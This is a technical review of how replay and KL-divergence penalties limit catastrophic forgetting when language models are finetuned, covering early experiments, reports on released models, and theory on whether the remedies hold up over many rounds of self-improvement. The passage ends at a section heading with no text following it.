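# Replay and divergence penalties against forgetting in finetuned language models, and whether they hold up under sustained self-improvement

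## Forgetting, the two remedies and the question of long horizons

A neural network trained on something new tends to lose abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The problem predates language models but also affects them. For example, a developer who trains a general-purpose chatbot further on medical questions may make it better at medicine but worse at arithmetic. Two remedies are common. Replay mixes old data, or a substitute for it, into the new training. A divergence penalty increases the training loss as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself. Researchers have mostly tested both over one or a few rounds of further training. Their effects over many rounds are much less clear, especially when the model produces its own training data.

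### How further training works

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining, the long first stage, adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Finetuning is any further training of that model on narrower data or rewards. All the model's abilities share the same weights, so finetuning for one purpose changes weights that other abilities depend on.

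Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each example, and each training step adjusts the weights to lower it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

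*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two algorithms that come up repeatedly, PPO and GRPO. PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses an extra network to predict how well a response will score, and compares the actual score with the prediction. It raises the probability of tokens that did better than predicted and lowers the rest, but stops pushing once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20 percent, from its value when the batch was sampled. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no extra network and instead samples several responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation and then updates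 the model much as PPO does.

PPO limits how far each update moves the model from where it was at the previous batch, while a divergence penalty measures the model's distance from a fixed point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two as similar in spirit, and over a short run they are. Over a long run they differ a great deal, because small changes can accumulate under PPO's limit. A token whose probability started at 0.001 and grew by the full 20 percent with every batch would be nearly certain within forty batches, without any single update breaking the limit.

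On-policy data are responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as human writers, another model, or an older copy of the same model. SFT usually uses off-policy data. PPO and GRPO use on-policy or nearly on-policy data, since they often update the model a few times on each batch before sampling again.

### What the remedies do

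The usual divergence penalty rests on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a question with two possible answers. The finetuned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, where the original gave 0.5 and 0.5. With the finetuned model first, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which comes to 0.37 nats. With the original first it is 0.51. A true distance would be the same both ways, so KL divergence is not one, although practitioners often call it that.

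The order of the two models in the KL divergence affects how strongly it penalizes forgetting. Suppose the finetuned model gives the second answer zero probability. With the finetuned model first, the divergence is 0.69 nats, the highest it can be in this example. With the original first, it is infinite, because the original still gives that answer half its probability. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning puts the current model first, so it heavily penalizes new responses that the old model would almost never have produced, but penalizes the loss of old responses fairly lightly.

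In training, the penalty is a deduction from the reward:

reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model).

The reference model is a frozen earlier model, most often the one produced by SFT, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training code estimates the divergence by sampling responses from the current model and comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to them. The estimate therefore covers only the prompts in the new training. If those are all mathematics problems, the penalty does not directly discourage changes in how the model writes French. Developers can also replace the reference with a recent copy of the model partway through training, which is called a reference reset. This lets the model keep changing, but the penalty no longer holds it close to the original reference.

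Replay mixes old examples into each batch of new ones, so every training step optimizes for both. If the old data is missing, developers can use self-generated replay, which samples text from a frozen earlier copy of the model. OpenAI combined the two remedies in InstructGPT, using a KL penalty and replayed pretraining text. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, lists storage and data privacy as the main drawbacks of replay. Penalties on updates avoid both problems because they need no old data.

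Either remedy helps a model keep its old abilities (stability) but may make it less able to learn new ones (plasticity). A large enough weight β on the divergence penalty prevents both forgetting and learning.

### From addition tables to game-playing agents

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered them all correctly, then taught it the 17 that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100 percent to 20 percent within the first five trials on the twos, to 1 percent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget old lists when they learn new ones, but gradually. French attributes the network's abrupt forgetting to its shared weights, which also let it generalise.

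Networks that saw old and new material together learned both, so the order of training caused the forgetting. The obvious remedy is to keep training on the old material. This is called rehearsal, and replay developed from it. In 1995 Anthony Robins described a version called pseudorehearsal, for cases where the old material is no longer available. Before the new training begins, the experimenter feeds the network made-up inputs, records its outputs, and mixes those pairs into the new data. Self-generated replay in language models applies the same idea on a larger scale.

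Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, took the penalty route. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, ties each weight to its old value with a kind of spring:

loss on the new task + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

Here θᵢ is a weight, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the overall stiffness. The stiffness had to vary between weights. On a series of digit-recognition tasks, equally stiff springs protected the old task fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the next one, while springs weighted by Fᵢ allowed the network to retain the old task and learn the new one. The group then trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with a maximum score of 10 for human-level play on all of them. Agents with ordinary training never scored above 1 in total, while agents with the springs learned several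 games. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on small image tasks that the method reduces forgetting considerably and slows new learning slightly. The springs limit changes to the weights and a KL penalty limits changes to the outputs, but the two methods are closely related mathematically.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for long sequences of tasks, since the stored data would have to grow with the number of tasks. Two years later, *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) gave reason to doubt this. Its method, CLEAR, trains a game-playing agent on equal parts new and stored experience. On the stored experience it adds two penalties, one for KL divergence from the agent's past policy and one for changes in its predictions of future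 reward. The KL term takes the past policy as its first argument, and this order penalises the loss of old behaviour. The agent cycled through three tasks in a simulated 3D world, and the scores below are averages over the whole of training.

| Training | Explore | Collect | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One after another, no remedy | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
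| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the two penalties | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replay only, no new experience | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

Replay accounted for most of the reduction in forgetting, and the divergence penalties added a smaller gain. Models trained with a replay buffer of 5 million scored about as well as those with a buffer ten times larger.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested plasticity, which many later experiments do not. They inserted a fourth task at different points in the cycle and found that the agent learned it equally well whether it came early or late. When the agent trained only on data from the buffer, it learned the fourth task less well the later the task arrived, because the task made up a smaller share of the stored data. These results are encouraging for combining replay with a penalty, but there were only three main tasks, they kept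 recurring, and the game itself supplied a correct score every time. A language model that writes and grades its own exercises has none of these advantages.

### Measuring what a model has lost

The standard way to measure forgetting in a language model is to compare its benchmark scores before and after finetuning. Another is to measure the finetuned model's loss on documents like those in its pretraining data, which shows how well it still predicts them. Loss picks up small changes and does not depend on answer format, but it gives little indication of which ability the model has forgotten.

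Benchmark scores are noisy. Lambert cites the team behind Olmo 3, an open language model, which found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of its evaluations even with the set-up held constant. Formatting alone can lower a score from 60 percent to almost zero, so a model that has only stopped presenting its answers in the expected form can appear to have forgotten the subject.

Some early researchers measured forgetting by how fast a network relearned the old material. French reports that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often recovered it very quickly, but later work found losses that were harder to reverse. When a benchmark score falls, a short period of retraining is therefore one way to check how easily the model can recover what it seems to have lost.

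### The open question

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that self-improving agents will have to manage their own learning. They spend only a few sentences on forgetting, where they argue that an agent that keeps acquiring capabilities must also preserve its core ones. They write that replay and divergence penalties "offer partial solutions", and that whether these can scale to sustained self-improvement "remains an open question". They do not test this question experimentally.

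A remedy that works well over one round of training may still fail over many. Suppose that, even with the remedy, a model loses 1 percent of its current score on some old benchmark each round. A model that starts at 70 drops to 69.3, which is well within the noise that the Olmo 3 developers found, so a careful experimenter would report no forgetting. After fifty such rounds the score is 42. Real losses need not compound like this. They may level off, or later rounds may restore what earlier ones removed, but we can't tell which from the results of a single round.

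How much this matters depends on what "self-improvement" means, and people use the word for quite different things. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a loop that runs without continuous human supervision and in which each round builds on the results of earlier ones. At least three arrangements fit that definition.

- **Repeated updates to one set of weights.** Each round starts from the weights that the previous round left behind. Small losses can add up, and a model that has lost an ability also writes worse training data for the next round.
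- **Retraining from an earlier checkpoint.** The developer keeps the data that the loop has accumulated, goes back to a saved copy of the model and finetunes that. Fifty rounds of data collection then cost one round of forgetting, although it may be a long one and the data may have got worse along the way.
- **Changes to memory or tools.** The weights stay fixed. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes new skills as short programs and stores them in a library. Such an agent can fail to find a skill it has saved, but its underlying model has forgotten nothing, and neither replay nor a KL penalty has any bearing on the failure.

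The open question mainly concerns repeated updates to one set of weights. A developer who restarts from a checkpoint for each update avoids much of the problem, so the practical case for the remedies depends partly on how expensive restarting is.

An experiment needs many rounds to show that a remedy scales, because three or four are too few to tell whether forgetting levels off or continues. It also needs a comparison run without the remedy, since some models forget little anyway. Experimenters have to test old abilities throughout the run, and some tests should cover material absent from the replay data and the reward, because a model might retain only what it rehearses.

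Finally, the model must still be learning at the end, since a frozen model would pass every test of retention. The fourth task in the CLEAR experiments is a good template for testing this. Liu and van der Schaar similarly propose measuring how efficiently self-improving agents learn a new task. They also warn that the tests must change as the agent does, which makes it hard to compare progress between round one and round fifty. Old abilities are easier to track because the model had them at the start, so the same test can be used throughout.

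## What builders of released models report

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was the first well-known model to combine both remedies in one objective. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three training steps. First, contractors wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them with SFT. Contractors then ranked outputs from the model, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to train the SFT model to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

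### InstructGPT's objective

In that last step, training maximises

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(z).

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the responses y that the current model π writes for them, and r is the reward model's score. The β term is the KL penalty relative to the SFT model, and OpenAI subtracts it token by token. With β at 0.02, if a response is a thousand times more likely under π than under the SFT model, the penalty lowers its score by about 0.14.

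The second average is the replay term. It is taken over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ is the weight on predicting them well. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every response in the reinforcement learning.

OpenAI added the KL penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which a model learns to write responses that the reward model scores too highly. It added the replay term to recover lost performance, because early runs had scored worse than GPT-3 on public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", meaning ability lost in training a model to do what people want.

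The scores below are for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. DROP and SQuADv2 test reading comprehension, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. "Few-shot" means the prompt includes solved examples, and "zero-shot" means it does not.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | KL penalty only | KL penalty and replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
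| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Replay helped in every row, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, translation and zero-shot SQuADv2. Zero-shot DROP hardly recovered. A model trained with SFT alone scored 15.8 on that test, so most of the loss probably happened before reinforcement learning began, and a penalty for diverging from the SFT model cannot undo it.

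### Why replay did more than a stronger penalty

OpenAI also tried to fix the regressions with the KL penalty alone, without replay. The team raised β in steps to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The reference for this test was GPT-3 itself. The reward fell sharply, and scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered. With replay, a γ of 20 or more was enough to recover both on the same model.

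The likely reason is that the two terms act on different text. The penalty applies only to the prompts used in the new training, which came from customers. Nearly half of those prompts were requests for free writing, under 3 percent were questions about a supplied passage, and over 96 percent of the data was in English. The penalty could therefore do little to protect reading comprehension or French. The replayed text came from the whole pretraining distribution, which is much broader.

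A divergence penalty can at best return the model to its reference, while replay continues the original training. This may be why the model with replay beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

The penalty was still useful alongside replay. Human raters gave poor marks to models with β at 0 or 2, and the best value was between 0.01 and 0.02.

Ouyang and colleagues also doubled the length of the small model's training run, with both the replay and divergence terms active, and repeated it with three random seeds. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and drifted to slightly below. The decline was small, and it's unclear whether the scores would have levelled off with further training.

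### Replay in recent models

Reinforcement learning now takes a much larger share of training compute. For InstructGPT, it used about 1.6 percent as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a reinforcement learning budget of more than 10 percent of pretraining compute. Some developers still use InstructGPT's replay term, but with hand-picked examples instead of raw pretraining text.

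Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, gives one of the more detailed replay recipes. The company Locai Labs finetuned Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, to add Welsh, knowledge of British customs and better use of a computer terminal. The mixture has about 116,000 examples, of which 22 percent are replay:

- 15,000 conversations from Nemotron's original finetuning data
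- about 8,200 new responses from the unmodified Nemotron to chat and instruction prompts
- about 2,000 long reasoning traces from the unmodified Nemotron

Replay makes up only about 10 percent of the data by token count, because the terminal sessions are so long. A replay fraction is therefore hard to interpret unless its unit is given. Drayson calls the replay data on-policy, although it comes from a frozen earlier model.

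Jupiter-N kept the old abilities that Drayson tested. It scored 94.0 percent to Nemotron's 93.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With reasoning switched on, the two models tied on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. On a Welsh science test the score rose from 54 to 72, although that test has only 50 questions.

Drayson reports no 120-billion-parameter run without replay, so the comparison comes from trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Finetuning without synthetic replay lowered IFEval from 88.7 to 86.1 and GSM8K from 85.8 to 81.7. Adding synthetic replay raised IFEval to 88.2, but GSM8K stayed low at 81.1. This fits the idea that replay mainly protects the skills that the replayed data covers, since the replayed prompts concerned chat and instructions. The evidence is weak, because Drayson changed the learning rate and other settings between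 runs, and the recovery on IFEval amounts to about eleven prompts out of 541. In another series, with reasoning off, a model finetuned on a mixture that included replay and synthetic Welsh conversations scored 76.9 on IFEval, compared with 83.7 for the original model.

The training method may also have limited forgetting, because it restricted how much the model could change. Drayson made a single pass through the data and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

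Nvidia publishes Nemotron's training data, which made direct replay possible. Many open-weight models come without their training data, so anyone adapting them needs a substitute. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) needed one when they adapted Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B to legal, tax and news work at Thomson Reuters. They continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens. About a third were company documents, a third were synthetic rewritings of those documents, and a third were general text, maths and code for replay. In trials on smaller models, carefully curated replay data raised coding scores by 5.4 points on average over a public alternative.

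Even with a third of the mixture devoted to replay, the model lost enough general ability that the team needed another remedy.

### Merging with an earlier model

That remedy was merging, which averages the weights of the model before and after training:

merged weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · new weights.

Merging a finetuned model with its base to recover lost skills requires no old data. *Replay on Demand* (2026) treats merging as an alternative to replay that needs no additional training. *Model Merging* (2026) describes this use of merging as common but less systematically studied than others.

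Chen and colleagues first tried training more gently on the legal and news data, using LoRA, lower learning rates or shorter runs. Each reduced forgetting but weakened the new learning by a similar amount. They then varied the learning rate, the number of tokens and α, and gave every merged model the same further training. Strong training followed by a merge that kept relatively little of the new weights beat gentle training on both legal and general tests.

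After merging, the Thomson team trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses and measures the model's changes against a frozen reference model. The team used some of the pairs to rehearse maths, science, safety and other abilities that earlier stages had weakened.

The finished model averaged 76.7 on general tests, compared with 73.5 for the original Qwen. But its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, and a robustness score from 66.7 to 60.3. The team's claim to have almost completely eliminated forgetting is more consistent with the average than with these two scores.

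The model lost three of the four coding points in the first stage, which changed how it answers politically sensitive questions. The later merge averaged the model with the checkpoint from just before the continued pretraining, which already had the lower coding score. If the drop is more than noise, it shows that a remedy that refers back only one stage can preserve earlier damage, which matters when training has many stages.

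Merging can also fail. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports tests on finetuned models with 7 billion parameters. Mixing in even a small share of the base weights lowered the performance of two models, one of them severely, and slightly improved a third. The paper's suggested explanation is that the weights had moved too far apart for averaging to work. Unlike these models, Thomson was trained further after merging, which could repair damage from the merge.

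*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a pipeline for CompassMax-V3-Thinking that merges the model with earlier SFT checkpoints before reinforcement learning. In the second phase of reinforcement learning, the developers replay problems from the first phase, but only those of medium to high difficulty. This saves computation, because a method like GRPO provides no training signal on a problem that the model solves every time, but the model also no longer trains on easy problems.

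### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

Some recipes have dropped InstructGPT's other remedy, the KL penalty. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, without any KL penalty during reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the team trained five specialists from one checkpoint, for search, office work, tool use, reasoning and instruction following, and then merged them. Because the specialists were trained separately, training one could not overwrite what another had learned, and any conflict between them could appear only in the merge.

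The merged model kept most of the specialists' gains. On a test of instruction following, the starting model scored 53.0, the specialist 60.7 and the merged model 65.2. On a banking customer-service test, the scores were 11.0, 24.0 and 19.5. The score on terminal work, which had no specialist, rose from 37.8 to 46.1.

These results provide little evidence about forgetting, because six of the seven benchmarks cover skills that a specialist had been trained on. The runs were also short, at 100 steps for tool use and 40 for search. The team kept other limits on training, including small learning rates, a cap on very large updates and, for two specialists, a bonus for varied responses.

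Reinforcement learning on maths caused more trouble for the smallest K2-Horizon model, which has 0.9 billion parameters. It led to entropy collapse, in which a model's responses become nearly identical and it stops finding better ones. The team then alternated rounds of maths and coding, and maths scores could improve again after a round of coding.

DeepSeek also trains specialists separately. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company replaced its mixed stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. In this method, one model writes responses and learns to match the probabilities that specialist models assign to each token. Developers usually do this by minimising a KL divergence, the same measure used in InstructGPT to keep a model close to its earlier version rather than to teach it new skills.

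Builders have not converged on dropping the penalty. Nvidia kept one in its long reasoning runs, while the company Skywork trained without one.

### How much a shipped recipe proves

A released model shows that its training recipe can produce a usable product, but rarely which step protected the old abilities. Successful builders can disagree about which steps to include. The K2 Team followed its merge with SFT on 330 billion tokens, while Chen and colleagues left out a separate SFT stage because, in their trials, plain SFT quickly eroded general ability even with replay in the mixture. Both teams produced competitive models.

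To find out what each ingredient did, a developer would have to repeat the training without it. Thomson's final run cost up to $450,000 in computing, so repeating it for every ingredient would be expensive. Builders mostly run their comparisons on small models, as Drayson did, and assume that the results carry over to larger ones. Controlled experiments on replay rates, which vary one setting at a time, are better evidence of the effect of replay.

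Published coefficients are also hard to reuse. The Thomson team tried β values of 5 and 10 in one DPO stage, while InstructGPT used 0.02. Thomson's β multiplies a difference in average log-ratios per token inside a different loss function, so the larger values do not mean that its constraint was hundreds of times stronger.

Builders also choose which abilities to test. Drayson reports no scores for French, German, Japanese or the other non-English languages that Nemotron already supported, although adding Welsh could plausibly have affected its performance in them.

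### Releases and continuous updates

These reports describe separate releases, and none describes a deployed model whose weights change continuously as people use it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that collecting new rankings and retraining on them "can be iterated continuously", but most of their rankings came from SFT models and only some from models already trained with PPO. The K2 Team calls its post-training a cycle that restarts with feedback on each release, but its K2-Horizon models began pretraining from fresh weights, so they carried over no forgetting from the team's previous model.

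Developers of closed models publish less about this. Readers can't tell from a new version number whether the developer trained the model from scratch or ran a few more training stages on the old weights.

Of these models, Thomson has the longest series of changes to one set of weights. After Alibaba's training, the weights went through a direct edit, three stages of DPO, one of continued pretraining, two of reinforcement learning and a merge. Engineers could test the model between stages and repair what had broken. A model that trains itself would have to do this without them.

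## What theory says each remedy can guarantee

Reports on released models leave the separate effects of replay and the KL penalty unclear. Theory can separate them, but only in simplified models of training. Most results cover a single round, though some extend to many.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take one prompt and a reward r(y) for each possible response y. With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

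average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns this into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*), with π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π\* add up to one. Because Z does not depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, the best policy is π\*, the reference distribution with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. This reweighting is called exponential tilting.

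Suppose β is 1 and the reference gives the correct answer 10 percent of the time. The correct answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. Tilting multiplies the odds of the correct answer, which start at 1 to 9, by e (about 2.72). Its probability rises to 23 percent, and more training with the same reward and reference leaves it there. With β at 0.2, the odds grow by a factor of e⁵, and the probability reaches 94 percent.

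The formula also limits forgetting. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least exp(−1/β) of its reference probability. That is 37 percent at β = 1. At β = 0.02, the value in InstructGPT, it is about 2 × 10⁻²², which is no protection at all. (InstructGPT's rewards did not have to lie in that range, so this is only an illustration.)

The penalty also limits what the model can learn. If the reference model assigns a response a probability of one in a million, a reward of 1 can raise that probability to one half only if β is about 0.07 or less. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

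These guarantees assume that training reaches the optimum and that the model can adjust its answer to each prompt independently. In practice, training stops before the optimum, and because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, changing its answer to one can change its answers to others.

### From a KL penalty to springs on the weights

For small changes in the weights, the KL penalty takes a simpler form. The divergence between the old and new models is zero at the old weights. Since it can't go lower, its slope there is zero too, and the first term that matters is quadratic. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive it for a language model:

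KL(old ‖ new) ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,old) · (θⱼ − θⱼ,old).

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its diagonal entry for a weight is large when a small change in that weight strongly affects the probabilities of the tokens the model writes. A model with billions of weights has far too many pairs of them to store the whole matrix. Keeping only the diagonal gives

½ Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²,

which is the set of springs in elastic weight consolidation. Luo and colleagues compute F from text that the old model writes, whereas the original method used fixed, labelled examples, but the form is the same.

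The order of the two models in the divergence makes almost no difference when the change is small. If a probability moves from 50 to 51 percent, both orders give about 0.0002 nats. If it moves from 50 to 90 percent, the divergence is 0.37 or 0.51 nats, depending on the order.

The quadratic approximation gets less accurate as the weights move further from where it was fitted. If the curvature changes smoothly, the error grows at most with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the quadratic term but can multiply the error by eight. By the fiftieth round, a penalty fitted before the first may therefore be a poor guide to what the old task depends on.

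How strongly each weight is held in place also depends on which prompts are used to compute the Fisher matrix F. Elastic weight consolidation uses data from the old task. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning uses the new prompts, so in effect it penalizes changes to weights that the new task depends on, but not to weights that matter only to old abilities.

### When replay is a KL penalty

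Replay and the KL penalty look like different remedies, but one version of each is the same. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, start from the divergence with the old model first:

KL(old ‖ new) = average of [ log p_old(x) − log p_new(x) ] over text x sampled from the old model.

The KL divergence from the old model to the new one, KL(old ‖ new), equals the new model's cross-entropy on text sampled from the old model, minus the old model's entropy. The entropy does not depend on the new model's weights, so it does not affect the gradient. The cross-entropy is the ordinary next-token loss on the sampled text. Self-generated replay is therefore a KL penalty in expectation.

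In the earlier two-answer example, the old model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the finetuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. On answers sampled from the old model, the average loss is 1.20 nats for the finetuned model and 0.69 for the old model. The difference, 0.51 nats, is the KL divergence.

The identity holds exactly only if the samples come from the old model's unaltered distribution. Sampling at a low temperature or discarding poor samples pulls the model towards the altered distribution instead. Replaying stored pretraining text pulls it towards the original data, including whatever the old model had not yet learned from that data.

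Replay is also noisier than a KL penalty, because it treats each sampled token as the one right answer, while the penalty can use the old model's probabilities for every possible next token. Marek and colleagues think this explains why the KL version did somewhat better in their experiments.

This version of the penalty takes the old model as the first argument of the divergence, whereas the usual one in reinforcement learning takes the new model first. It also covers the old model's whole range of text rather than responses to the new prompts. For small changes to the model, only the second difference matters.

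### Old prompts and new prompts

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how much performance an old task can lose:

loss on the old task ≤ B · √( (H/2) · D ).

B is the range of the old task's reward, and H is the maximum response length in tokens. D is the average per-token KL divergence, with the old model as the first argument, over the old model's responses to the old task's prompts.

The proof has three main steps. The difference in average reward is at most B times the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of responses. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between whole responses. Finally, that divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, or H times their mean.

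The guarantee is very weak for responses of realistic length. With B = 1 and H = 1,000, the limit reaches 1, the largest possible loss, once D is 0.002 nats, roughly the divergence when an even choice between two tokens shifts to 53–47. To guarantee a loss below 0.05, D must stay below 0.000005, which allows a shift only to about 50.16–49.84. Reasoning models often write much longer responses, and the permitted divergence is inversely proportional to length.

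The theorem covers the worst case, in which every change in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Many changes only swap one phrase for an equivalent one, so the divergence can exceed 0.002 without the model forgetting anything. Practical values of the KL penalty may well reduce forgetting, but this theorem can't prove it.

Pinsker's inequality holds with the two models in either order, so a similar limit applies when the new model comes first. The choice of prompts matters more, because the theorem depends on the divergence on old prompts, while the usual penalty measures it on new ones. Without an assumption connecting the two sets, limiting the divergence on one does not limit it on the other.

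If some training prompts come from the old task, the average divergence over all training prompts limits the divergence on that task. With 1 percent of prompts from the old task, the divergence there is at most 100 times the average. But guaranteeing a drop of less than 0.05 would then require a measured average below 0.00000005. Luo and colleagues instead approximate the divergence on old prompts without using old data, and build a training method on that approximation.

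### Where training ends up

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a model with two behaviours, old and new. Each is a Gaussian distribution with the same spread, and a share s of the model's output comes from the old one. In the simplest case, the model already represents both behaviours perfectly, and training can change only s.

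SFT on new data alone drives s, the model's weight on the old behaviour, to zero. If the two behaviours don't overlap, the loss is −log(1 − s). It is 0.69 nats when s is one half and 0.11 when s is one tenth, and reaches zero only when the old behaviour has gone. SFT drives s to zero for any two distinct distributions, not just bell curves.

With replay, the model keeps exactly what it rehearses. If a fraction λ of the training data comes from the old behaviour, the best value of s is λ. The old examples must be in the training data. If the developer instead mixes old outputs into the model's own output, the trained share is still zero, and the only old behaviour left is what the developer added.

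For reinforcement learning, the analysis uses a reverse KL objective, with the current model as the first argument, that pulls the model towards a target containing both behaviours. At the optimum, the model matches the target, so the old behaviour keeps its share. The pull on an old component that is already correct also shrinks quickly as the behaviours move apart, because it contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is their separation in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

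This result is more favourable to reinforcement learning than to SFT, but much of the difference arises because the reinforcement learning target already includes the old behaviour, while the SFT objective contains only the new. In practice the old behaviour enters the target through the reference model, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. In the same analysis, one objective that strongly favours high-reward responses loses the old behaviour when its KL penalty is too weak. Another method, which tilts a frozen reference, can only reweight behaviours the reference already has.

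When the target already includes the old behaviour, replay leaves the optimum unchanged but makes batches without any old behaviour rarer. If the old share is 1 percent, a batch of 64 samples contains no old behaviour 53 percent of the time. Replacing 5 percent of the sampling with replay cuts that to 2 percent. Training then has to weight the samples to correct for the extra old ones, but no weight exceeds 1.05.

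The two-behaviour model has no prompts, which limits how far its conclusions apply to language models. A language model may write French in a tiny share of its text and still answer every question in French well. A fall in a behaviour's share of the output amounts to forgetting mainly when old and new behaviours compete to answer the same prompt.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion about replay by analysing a one-layer transformer with simplified attention as it learns facts, such as where a person works. Without a remedy, the new data alone determine where training converges. With replay, the old data also help determine that point. They argue that a penalty like elastic weight consolidation changes how fast training converges but not where.

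That claim about penalties needs a strong assumption. Consider a single weight, where the new task's loss is lowest at θ_new and a spring pulls towards θ_old. The combined loss is lowest at

θ = (a · θ_new + c · θ_old) / (a + c),

where a is the curvature of the new loss and c is the stiffness of the spring. Any stiffness above zero moves the end point, and equal values of a and c put it halfway. Only a weight with no spring travels all the way to θ_new. Wang and colleagues' conclusion relies on there being some such weights, with importance near zero, among those that store each old fact. They consider this unavoidable in a model that stores many facts.

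The claim also concerns penalties on weights and doesn't extend to every KL penalty on outputs. A KL penalty computed on text sampled from the old model moves the end point just as replay does, because the two objectives are the same in expectation.

Wang and colleagues tested their predictions on small language models trained on invented biographies of 100,000 people and then on those of 20,000 more. Elastic weight consolidation slowed forgetting but didn't change its final level. Replay lowered that level, and replaying one biography for each person worked better than replaying two for half of them.

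Self-generated replay was much less reliable in these tests than the identity might suggest. A model with 160 million parameters was trained on data that was half self-generated replay. Its accuracy on the first token of the original people's details fell from about 95 percent to 21 percent with an existing method whose samples were very repetitive, and to 56 percent when the group prompted the old model with carefully chosen snippets of the new text. The identity describes an average over everything the old model could write, and a finite sample may leave out most of the facts.

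### Resetting the reference every round

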